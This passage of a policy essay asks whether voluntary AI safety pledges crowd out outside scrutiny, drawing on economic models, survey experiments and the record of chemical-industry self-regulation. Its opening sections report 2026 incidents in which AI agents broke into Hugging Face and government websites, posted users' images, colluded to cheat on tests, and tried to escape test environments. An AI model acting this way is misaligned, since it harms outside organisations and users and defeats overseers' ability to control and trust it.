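The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The AI Act gives the Commission powers of inspection that no pledge provides. However, some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the incidents happened. If they are right, the Act would leave some of a company's riskiest work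 to be governed by its own promises.

There are no reports that any of these regulators cited a pledge as a reason to hold back. The accord is still the best example of a pledge working as reassurance, and it did not restrain the FTC.

### What reporters and experts added

Most of what the public knows about the incidents came from the companies. OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face and that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and Anthropic revealed three cases of its own. OpenAI also said that its staff had failed for weeks to notice models colluding to cheat on tests, the most striking detail in The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

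Outsiders still supplied facts that the companies had not volunteered. Hugging Face raised the first alarm, and Albanese made the Australian breaches public. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* that independent researchers uncovered more cases involving OpenAI's agents. Reuters and The New York Times reported on attempts to hack other sites, including US government sites.

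The largest scoop was *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published on 26 September. It cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm.

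A big total is also unsurprising given how many tests the companies run. Anthropic had just reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment designed so that the model could not otherwise finish its task. If a company saw that rate across a million runs, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would record

1,000,000 × 0.015 = 15,000 attempts

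without a single one necessarily reaching a real system. The company had published the rate, but it took a reporter to tell the public about the scale of the investigations.

Within two days, Florida's attorney general cited the article when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Press scrutiny can therefore lead to legal scrutiny even when reporters cannot verify the underlying records.

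Expert investigators had better access, but the companies granted it. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess how its models had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic said it was discussing a similar review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. These experts could examine evidence that no journalist had seen, after the company had decided there was something to investigate.

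A much broader group of experts criticised Anthropic without special access. Their statement, released on 18 November, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, by the Center for AI Safety's count. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.

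Critics could quote Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause against it, as they had quoted Google's commitment when its model card was late. Without that pledge, the organisers could have criticised Anthropic's conduct but not its change of position. The pledge therefore increased outside scrutiny, though collecting a thousand signatures does not verify what happens inside the company.

None of this settles whether reporters had previously gone easy on companies with pledges. That would require counting critical stories about comparable companies with and without pledges, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't provide that comparison because both had safety frameworks. OpenAI attracted more hostile coverage in September, but it also had more incidents to explain and had kept the Australian government waiting.

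### Why rivals check each other, and why they might stop

Competitors have the expertise and the commercial motive to expose a weak safety claim. They also have reason to worry about each other's accidents, since an accident at one company can lead to subpoenas for all of them.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and each let the other publish its findings that August, including unflattering ones. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models avoided factual errors partly by refusing to answer, which they did in up to 70% of cases on some tests.

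But each company took part voluntarily and tested only the other's models, not how the other operated. The exercise would not have caught the incidents of 2026, because those arose from how companies set up and monitored their tests, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 did more to uncover problems at Anthropic than the earlier tests had, because Anthropic learned from it what to look for in its own records. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then politely criticized its competitor by listing several ways its own incidents differed, most of them flattering to Anthropic. The criticism relied on OpenAI's public account, which Anthropic had no means of checking for completeness.

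Public disagreements between the companies have been less useful as checks. In November 2026 Axios reported a dispute over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Without naming Anthropic, Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. The dispute was about what each company believes, and it gave outsiders no new evidence about whether any company's safeguards work.

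Shared pledges could make companies less willing to criticize their rivals. A company that has kept a promise badly is in no position to accuse another of doing the same. The signatories also all benefit while the public trusts the pledge, since a breach by any of them could persuade lawmakers to replace it with something stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic acquired this common interest when they signed the White House accord. There is no clear case of either keeping quiet about the other for this reason, but such silence would be hard to detect.

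On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then get less or pay more. The court will have to decide whether public calls for caution amount to such an agreement.

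The suit exposes a difficulty with mutual checking. In August Anthropic had called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way for the industry to slow down together. Companies could verify a slowdown only by learning about each other's training runs and release plans, which competitors normally have legal reasons not to share. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

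Fear of such lawsuits may discourage companies from inspecting each other, or give them a respectable excuse not to. A broad exemption is also risky, because companies that coordinate closely may lose the commercial motive to expose one another. An independent inspector would avoid much of the problem by collecting the sensitive information and reporting only whether each company was complying.

### Why a scandal reveals little about the months before it

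The response to the incidents counts against the strongest version of the claim that voluntary commitments erode external verification. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry, and Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution. Both companies still faced subpoenas, hostile reporting and demands for an explanation once the break-ins were public.

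However, crowding out is mainly a claim about quieter times, and the uproar over the incidents is not evidence of how closely regulators and reporters had been watching beforehand. News that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems would have caused an uproar whether they had been watching both companies closely before July or had been complacent for years. The uproar might even have been louder after years of complacency, as officials rushed to ask questions they had neglected.

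No outsider is known to have learned of Anthropic's incidents in April, or of OpenAI's internal warnings in May and June, before the companies disclosed them. This failure of outside checking is consistent with the idea that pledges had made people complacent, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that outsiders lacked the access needed to see the problems, with or without a pledge.

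The FTC was already asking questions before the scandal, which is slight evidence against complacency if those questions were about safety. The agency's powers range from misleading safety claims to how companies charge for subscriptions, and an inquiry into billing would not show whether anyone was checking the safety of AI agents.

Scandals also give a biased sample of failures. The intrusion at Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI then recognised its own models. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters had no known victim to report it, and the public learned of it only from Anthropic. Counting the subpoenas and headlines that followed known incidents cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

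## Models and experiments on whether corporate pledges weaken support for regulation

Nobody can observe whether stricter laws would have followed if AI companies had made no pledges in 2023. Economists have instead modeled when a company would profit from using a pledge to avoid a law. Political scientists and lawyers have run experiments in which only some people, picked at random, learn about a pledge. Most of this work concerns environmental pledges, which companies have made for decades.

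### When a cheap pledge can head off a law

Suppose, hypothetically, that a proposed law would cost an industry 100 and has a 50% chance of passing. The industry can make a pledge that costs 10 and cuts the chance to 20%. Its expected costs are:

without the pledge: 0.5 × 100 = 50

with the pledge: 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30

The industry saves 20 by pledging, even though the law may pass anyway. It would pay up to 30 for the pledge, because a 30-point fall in the chance of the law is worth 30 to it.

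Whether the public gains depends on what the pledge delivers. Say the law would bring the public benefits worth 150, and the pledge brings benefits worth b whether or not the law passes:

without the pledge: 0.5 × 150 = 75

with the pledge: b + 0.2 × 150 = b + 30

The public gains only if b is more than 45. If the pledge did as much good per unit of cost as the law, b would be 15, and the public would end up with 45 instead of 75. But the first improvements are often the cheapest, so b might be 60 for a pledge that focused on those. The public would then end up with 90, and the industry would be better off too.

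Forestalling a law looks even better once we count the time and money that campaigning takes. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats citizens who campaign for a law much like a competitor considering whether to enter a market. They will campaign only if the law would improve their lives enough to justify the effort and expense. A company usually deters a competitor by making entry less rewarding. Here, companies deter a campaign by giving citizens part of what they want in advance, so they have less to gain from campaigning. If the pledge in the example also saved citizens 20 in campaign costs, they would gain from any pledge worth more than 25.

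Maxwell and colleagues also looked at releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by releasing less. This is good evidence that companies act when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their action prevented one.

The economist Thomas Lyon argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that the public is unlikely to be harmed when companies forestall regulation through voluntary action. If an industry does too little, citizens can still campaign for regulation, using the resources they saved by not campaigning earlier.

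This argument's weak point is its assumption that citizens know what the industry has done. The chance of a law depends on what people believe about a pledge, but the benefits depend on what companies do. In the example, an industry could make the pledge, do nothing, and still cut the chance of a law to 20% for as long as nobody found out. The public's expected benefit would then be 30 instead of 75. Lyon's reassurance therefore works best where outsiders can check companies' performance, which they mostly can't do for AI companies.

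In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled companies, activists and a regulator over time. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Who benefits depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. Without one, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain from being able to pressure them. With an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to pre-empt public rules, and the same private bargaining leaves activists worse off and companies better off. By this reasoning, a pledge is most useful where the government would not have regulated, and most suspect where it was about to.

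Lyon was more concerned about voluntary programmes that governments sponsor. In the United States these tend to appear when a law has little chance of passing. The Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy in early 1993, gave up by June, and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. An industry that expects such a programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill. The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to this case than to ordinary forestalling, because the president already opposed new AI safety rules when the companies signed.

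### When a pledge invites a stricter law

A company that goes beyond the law may also show the government that a stricter law is affordable. In Denicolò (2008), *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, a government would like to require a cleaner technology if it is cheap, but doesn't because it fears the technology is expensive. The companies know the true cost, and one of them can use the technology more cheaply than its rival. That company may switch early so that the government will make everyone switch, since the law would raise its rival's costs by more than its own.

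The government can believe the signal only if a company would not send it when the technology is actually expensive. Denicolò shows how this can work with a numerical example in which the efficient company's profit is 100 when both companies use the dirty technology.

| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies use the dirty technology | 100 | 100 |
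| Only the efficient company switches | 100 | 56.25 |
| A law makes both companies switch | 156.25 | 126.56 |

If the technology is cheap, the efficient company loses nothing by switching first and gains 56.25 once the law binds its rival. If the technology is expensive, switching first is a bluff that loses the company 43.75 before the law and gains it 26.56 afterward. Bluffing can be profitable only if the period after the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it (43.75 ÷ 26.56), perhaps because it lasts longer. An early switch is reliable evidence that the technology is cheap when the ratio is below 1.65, but above that some companies will bluff, and the government may pass a law that does more harm than good.

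Denicolò acknowledges that the conditions are restrictive. The company must profit from the law despite its own higher costs and care enough about later profits. The government must be unwilling to act on its existing beliefs, but willing to change its mind if costs turn out to be low. Still, some cases fit. When California tightened its petrol standards in 1992, the industry's association strongly opposed the rules, but its largest firm, Arco, supported them.

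Lyon's example is DuPont, the leading producer of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An international treaty already required production to be halved by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999, and by June 1990 governments had amended the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in making substitutes and profited most. Many people credited its promise with bringing about the tougher treaty, although governments had also seen the new evidence.

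In *Regulation*, Lyon distinguished between an industry acting together, which usually wants to protect itself from a law, and a single company acting alone, which may want a law it can use against its rivals. AI safety frameworks look more like industry-wide action, because nearly every leading developer has one. Publishing a framework also costs little, so it gives legislators little evidence about whether a pause or an independent audit would be affordable.

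Letting METR's staff work in its offices required more of Anthropic than a pledge would have. It also gave outsiders more information, because they could see that a leading developer could give evaluators deep access and keep operating. California's bill on independently verified safety reports followed within about two months, as Denicolò's theory would predict, but the break-ins by AI agents that summer are at least as likely to explain it.

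The theory also gives some support to Andrew Ferguson's suspicion that AI companies want regulation as a moat against smaller competitors. However, a law that a company wants for selfish reasons can still be good for the public, and in Denicolò's model this is the normal outcome when the signal is honest.

### Binding promises in a simulated AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI development directly, as a race between two teams to build a valuable system. A careful team spends resources on safety precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless team skips them and moves at a faster speed, s, but if it wins, there is a probability p that a disaster destroys everything it has gained.

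If the prize is very large and the race short, two thresholds determine what happens. Two careless teams earn s times as much per round as two careful ones, but keep it only if no disaster occurs. They therefore do better than careful teams if

s × (1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/s

Careful teams tend to win out without any help only if the risk is much higher:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. The teams face a dilemma between these two values, because both would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes them to rush.

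Punishing every careless team helps in the dilemma zone but also discourages rushing when the risk is below 33%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They propose letting teams voluntarily sign a mutual promise to work safely. If both sign and one cheats, the other team or an outside institution slows the cheater down. Teams that don't sign can rush without being punished.

Han and colleagues tested safety pledges in simulated populations of 100 teams that tended to copy whichever strategies were doing well. At low risk, most teams openly refused to sign and rushed. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy was to sign, work safely, and punish partners who cheated. At higher risks, most teams were careful without signing anything. The results were close to what the researchers wanted in every zone, although some cheats survived when punishment slowed the punisher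 as much as the cheat.

The model offers poor support for the pledges that AI companies have actually made. Promises in the model are binding, and a team always finds out if its partner has cheated, so the model assumes the external verification that the real pledges lack. It also contains no voters or legislators, so it can't show whether a promise would make them less watchful.

The term "over-regulation" can also mislead. When a disaster happens in the model, the careless team loses its own winnings and nobody else is harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. If the public were harmed too, the highest acceptable risk would have to be much lower.

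In the model, teams that sign and punish cheats will rush if their partner refuses to sign. This is realistic, as Anthropic adopted a similar position in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

### The case that pledges reduce support

The forestalling theory assumes that people want a law less once they hear about a pledge. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption on three groups that ask for environmental regulation: the public, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

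The researchers told participants different things about companies' voluntary action, including whether the whole industry had joined, and then compared participants' support for stricter government rules.

Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to want tough regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, which makes sense if people think a law is still needed for companies that stay out.

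The result for activists suggests that even committed campaigners may not see through a pledge. The result for officials matters more for policy because they might write or enforce the rules.

Malhotra and colleagues also saw limits to pledges as a political strategy. One limit may be that an industry has to persuade all its members to take part to get the full effect. Leading AI developers have come close to this, though xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 4 shows that a company can sign up without taking part.

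However, participants in an experiment react moments after reading about a pledge. In politics, critics have time to answer it and companies have time to break it.

### The case that they don't

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found something close to the opposite. In two studies they examined what happens to public support for a law when companies announce that they have already adopted the practice it would require, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. People might conclude that the private sector has the problem in hand. Or they might notice for the first time that there is a problem for the law to solve. The announcements could increase support for legislation, and the effect depended on a person's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe earlier evidence of a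 moderate rise in support after commitments by individual firms, particularly among conservatives. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for companies' efforts in these areas.)

Kim, Macey and Underhill then ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants chosen to represent the US population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards, and based their materials on real company statements.

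In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Separately, some learned that the company supported a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles, some learned that it opposed the bill, and the rest learned nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.

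The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved participants' opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company noticeably more persuasive when it took a side. This result fits poorly with the theory that a good reputation gives a company political influence, at least with the public.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effects on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. They also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel obliged to support it. The possible laws were a ban on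 lawn and garden use, a complete ban, and a labelling requirement.

Support was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among people who had not, and about 5 points higher when the same people answered with the information than without it. Both increases were statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide pledge and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

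This replication asked each person for an opinion both with and without the pledge. The same method produced the larger change in the Walmart results, which is evidence against the possibility that a real effect was hidden because people stuck to their first answer to look consistent.

### What could reconcile the findings

Two opposing reactions may explain part of the disagreement. Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. But participants who read about Walmart also thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, and people who thought that supported regulation more. The two reactions nearly cancelled out. Kim and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so the study does not prove that the beliefs changed support for regulation, but opposing reactions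 could explain why results change direction from one study to the next.

A pledge by a whole industry should make people more likely to think the problem is already being fixed, because no companies are left for a law to change. A pledge by one large company shows that the change is possible but leaves the rest of the industry as it was. This matches the difference between the 2018 study and the studies of individual firms, and Lyon drew the same contrast between the chemical industry and DuPont. It doesn't explain why an industry-wide pledge had so little effect in the replication.

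The results may also differ because different kinds of people took part. The replication tested ordinary Americans, so it casts doubt on the earlier result for the public but provides little evidence about activists or officials. Kim and colleagues conclude that pledges do not necessarily weaken public support for regulation. They leave open whether pledges help companies that lobby regulators directly, or lead activists to campaign against firms instead of for laws.

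The laws also differed. Dana and Nadler asked about requiring the practice companies had adopted, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the pledge. A pledge might make the practices it covers look workable and stricter rules look excessive. California's experience fits this idea well, since legislators turned safety frameworks into law and dropped independent audits. But one of the laws in the Walmart experiment was a complete ban, and that experiment showed no sign that a modest pledge reduced support for strict rules.

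The better evidence now suggests that effects on the general public are small in either direction. Kim and colleagues tried to produce a large effect and failed. For officials and activists, the 2018 result is still the best evidence, and it should worry people who rely on those groups to press for outside checks.

### What people think about rules for AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. Recent surveys about AI generally show that people prefer compulsory rules, though how strongly depends a great deal on the question asked.

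The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. Respondents preferred mandatory to voluntary review of advanced AI by 65% to 22%, and government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, and some of its questions described the safeguards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, goals few people would oppose.

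Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a subtler method and found a much weaker preference for government rules over company rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but chose proposals written by governments only about 3 points more often than those written by firms.

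The design accounts for some of the difference. In about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same kind of author, which pulls the average towards zero. Excluding those pairs would raise the gap to roughly 5 points (3 ÷ 0.57), still far below the institute's 38. People who say they want government in charge may care about it less when they have to weigh it against other things. The preference for government was clear in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, but Indians and South Africans had no significant preference and Brazilians slightly favoured rules written by technology firms.

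A third survey is more relevant to complacency. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed responses collected from 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. They measured trust in AI companies partly by asking whether the creators of large language models put safety before profits. People who trusted the companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with 0.27 standard deviations less support, or 0.14 less after controlling for how dangerous people thought AI was. With the same control, trust in the companies no longer predicted opposition to banning advanced AI.

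The survey by Bullock and colleagues shows only a correlation between trust in companies and lower support for regulation. It does not establish that pledges weaken support by raising trust, since people who dislike regulation may already be readier to trust companies. In the Coca-Cola experiment, promises improved people's opinion of the company but did not change their support for the law. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI needs regulation, though that is a broader question than whether to slow AI down.

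All three surveys measured attitudes, but none tested the effect of a pledge. Researchers could test this by showing the Seoul commitments to a random half of respondents and asking everyone about compulsory audits. The 2026 poll suggests that three years of pledges had not persuaded most American voters that voluntary review was enough, but their support for compulsory review might have been higher without the pledges.

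Support for a law is also only an indirect measure of inspection. A law can pass without requiring outside checks, as California's SB 53 did, and an agency can send inspectors to fewer sites without any change in public opinion or the law. The officials in the 2018 study come closest to the people who make such decisions, but they were giving their views on regulation, not assigning inspectors or checking a company's records.

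## Responsible Care and other voluntary programmes in American industry

Agency records show how officials treat companies that make pledges, while opinion experiments can only suggest this. In the United States these records go back decades, and since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also collected figures on toxic pollution from individual factories. Researchers have used both sources to study voluntary programmes, the best known of which is the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

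### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt every American chemical company. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so even a careful company could do little to protect its reputation.

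The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals, and emergency planning with neighbours.

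The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but didn't set performance targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum reduction. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness when a developer sets its own thresholds.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association, with no outside check required. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the lack of punishment, since it limits how far companies in the same industry may punish each other.

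King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, which had no government inspector to back it, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety standards for American nuclear plants. The institute twice passed its own critical assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Whether members polluted less

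King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members of Responsible Care owned about a third of the plants. To measure pollution, the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then worked out how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

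The companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. They were also larger and better known, judging by a survey in which King and Lenox asked business students which company names they recognised. Large, well-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The heavier polluters may have joined for protection, because a company that had signed the codes could say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

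After 1990, members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not helped.

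The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the pledge shifted scrutiny from the companies that made it to those that didn't. This fits the theory of crowding out well, but King and Lenox measured pollution, not attention. Another possible explanation is that members reported their own emissions more carefully than other companies did from the start, which would have made them look dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

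Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, they predicted each firm's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants. Those characteristics could influence the firm's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

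Their answer was also unfavourable. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite both studies as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counter-productive, but note that other researchers argue just as strongly that such programmes work.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. One possible reason is that the industry founded the programme to repair its reputation. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, but few people notice if a plant releases somewhat more of a toxic chemical each year.

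*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that when Lenox presented follow-up research that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* recounts that independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005. That was 16 years after the programme began and 21 years after Bhopal. How much certification adds depends on who chooses and pays the certifier.

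In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped reform the programme. He has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports his claim. The outside check came from these two academics rather than from the pledge itself. They showed that the pledge was not working, and could do so only because the law had forced companies to publish their emissions.

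### The laws the programme did not prevent

The chemical industry wanted to avoid regulation. King and Lenox write that its association was founded in 1872 to protect members from harmful laws and was still strongly committed to keeping outsiders from intervening. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) lists avoiding costly government intervention among the association's stated reasons for creating Responsible Care. Responsible Care is therefore a good place to look for evidence that voluntary programmes forestall regulation.

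Congress responded to Bhopal before the industry did. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required factories to tell the public about the dangerous chemicals they stored and released. It created the Toxics Release Inventory, the source of the pollution figures in both studies that compared the emissions of Responsible Care members with those of other companies. The programme began three years after the law passed, so it cannot have prevented it.

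In November 1990, just over a year after the programme started, Congress amended the Clean Air Act, requiring the EPA to limit emissions of a long list of toxic air pollutants. A new section, 112(r), required plants holding large amounts of dangerous substances to plan for accidents. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) discusses this section alongside Responsible Care, which also required managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but did not prescribe any technology or level of safety.

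Responsible Care did not hold off regulation altogether. The chemical industry made a detailed pledge, with nearly all its largest companies taking part, and still faced a major new law within 13 months. The programme might have weakened that law, the 1990 clean air amendments, but a bill was already before Congress when Responsible Care began, which left little time for the pledge to change legislators' minds. It may have had more influence by discouraging later proposals, but there is no record of laws that nobody proposed.

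The 1986 law did more for verification than the pledge did. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few industries have to report so much. The AI laws passed in California and New York mostly require documents that each developer writes in its own terms, which are much harder to compare than emissions reported in pounds.

### When inspectors should visit volunteers less

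Even a programme that fails to prevent new laws might lead officials to enforce the existing ones less strictly. This is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agency oversees 100 plants, half of which have joined a voluntary programme, and can make 40 inspections a year. Thirty of the 100 plants are breaking the rules, and inspectors always find the violation when they visit one. The agency has been making 20 visits to each group and is considering moving ten visits from the volunteers to the other plants.

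| | The best plants volunteered | The worst plants volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers breaking the rules | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Other plants breaking the rules | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Violations caught with 20 visits to each group | 2 + 10 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Violations caught with 10 visits to volunteers and 30 to others | 1 + 15 = 16 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

If the best plants volunteered, the agency catches four more violations with the same number of inspections. If the worst plants volunteered for cover, it catches four fewer. In general:

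change in violations caught = visits moved × (others' violation rate − volunteers' violation rate)

Moving ten visits gives 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +4 in the first case and 10 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −4 in the second.

The agency does not know in advance which case it is in. Even if the worst plants volunteered, the number of violations found among volunteers drops from ten to five, which could look like success. The share of visits that uncover a violation is a better measure, and it stays at half. But the agency can calculate that share only if it keeps visiting some volunteers, preferably chosen at random. If it exempts them completely, it loses the evidence that could show the exemption was a mistake.

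Besides catching violations, inspections can also lead plants to pollute less. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American plants reduced their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. If that held for every plant, an inspection would remove 15 tonnes at a plant emitting 100 tonnes and 1.5 tonnes at a plant emitting ten. An agency could therefore catch more violations by not inspecting large volunteers and still end up with dirtier air.

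### Fewer inspections for joining the 33/50 programme

The EPA started its first formal programme of voluntary pollution cuts in 1991. It asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and named the programme 33/50 after these targets. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, of which 1,294 joined. The targets were not enforceable, and the agency said participants would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention".

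Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether that was true. They followed 319 manufacturing companies with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995, and allowed for differences in the plants' earlier pollution, compliance records, location and industry. They estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and had made a plant 44% less likely to face enforcement action, such as a formal notice or a lawsuit.

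Companies that joined were inspected less often than companies with similar records that did not, so the lower inspection rate was not simply a response to cleaner plants. It appears to have been a reward for joining, which the EPA had said it would not give. This is the clearest evidence from any of these programmes that a pledge can crowd out external checking.

The raw figures are less dramatic. Before the programme took effect, inspectors visited participants' plants in 32% of the years Innes and Sam observed, and other companies' plants in 25%. Afterwards the figures were 30% and 28%. Participants lost most of the extra attention they used to get, but inspectors still visited them. The average number of inspections per plant rose by about the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam attribute this to participants being much larger and inspectors increasingly concentrating on large firms.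 The explanation is reasonable, but it means the estimated fall depends heavily on the statistical adjustments.

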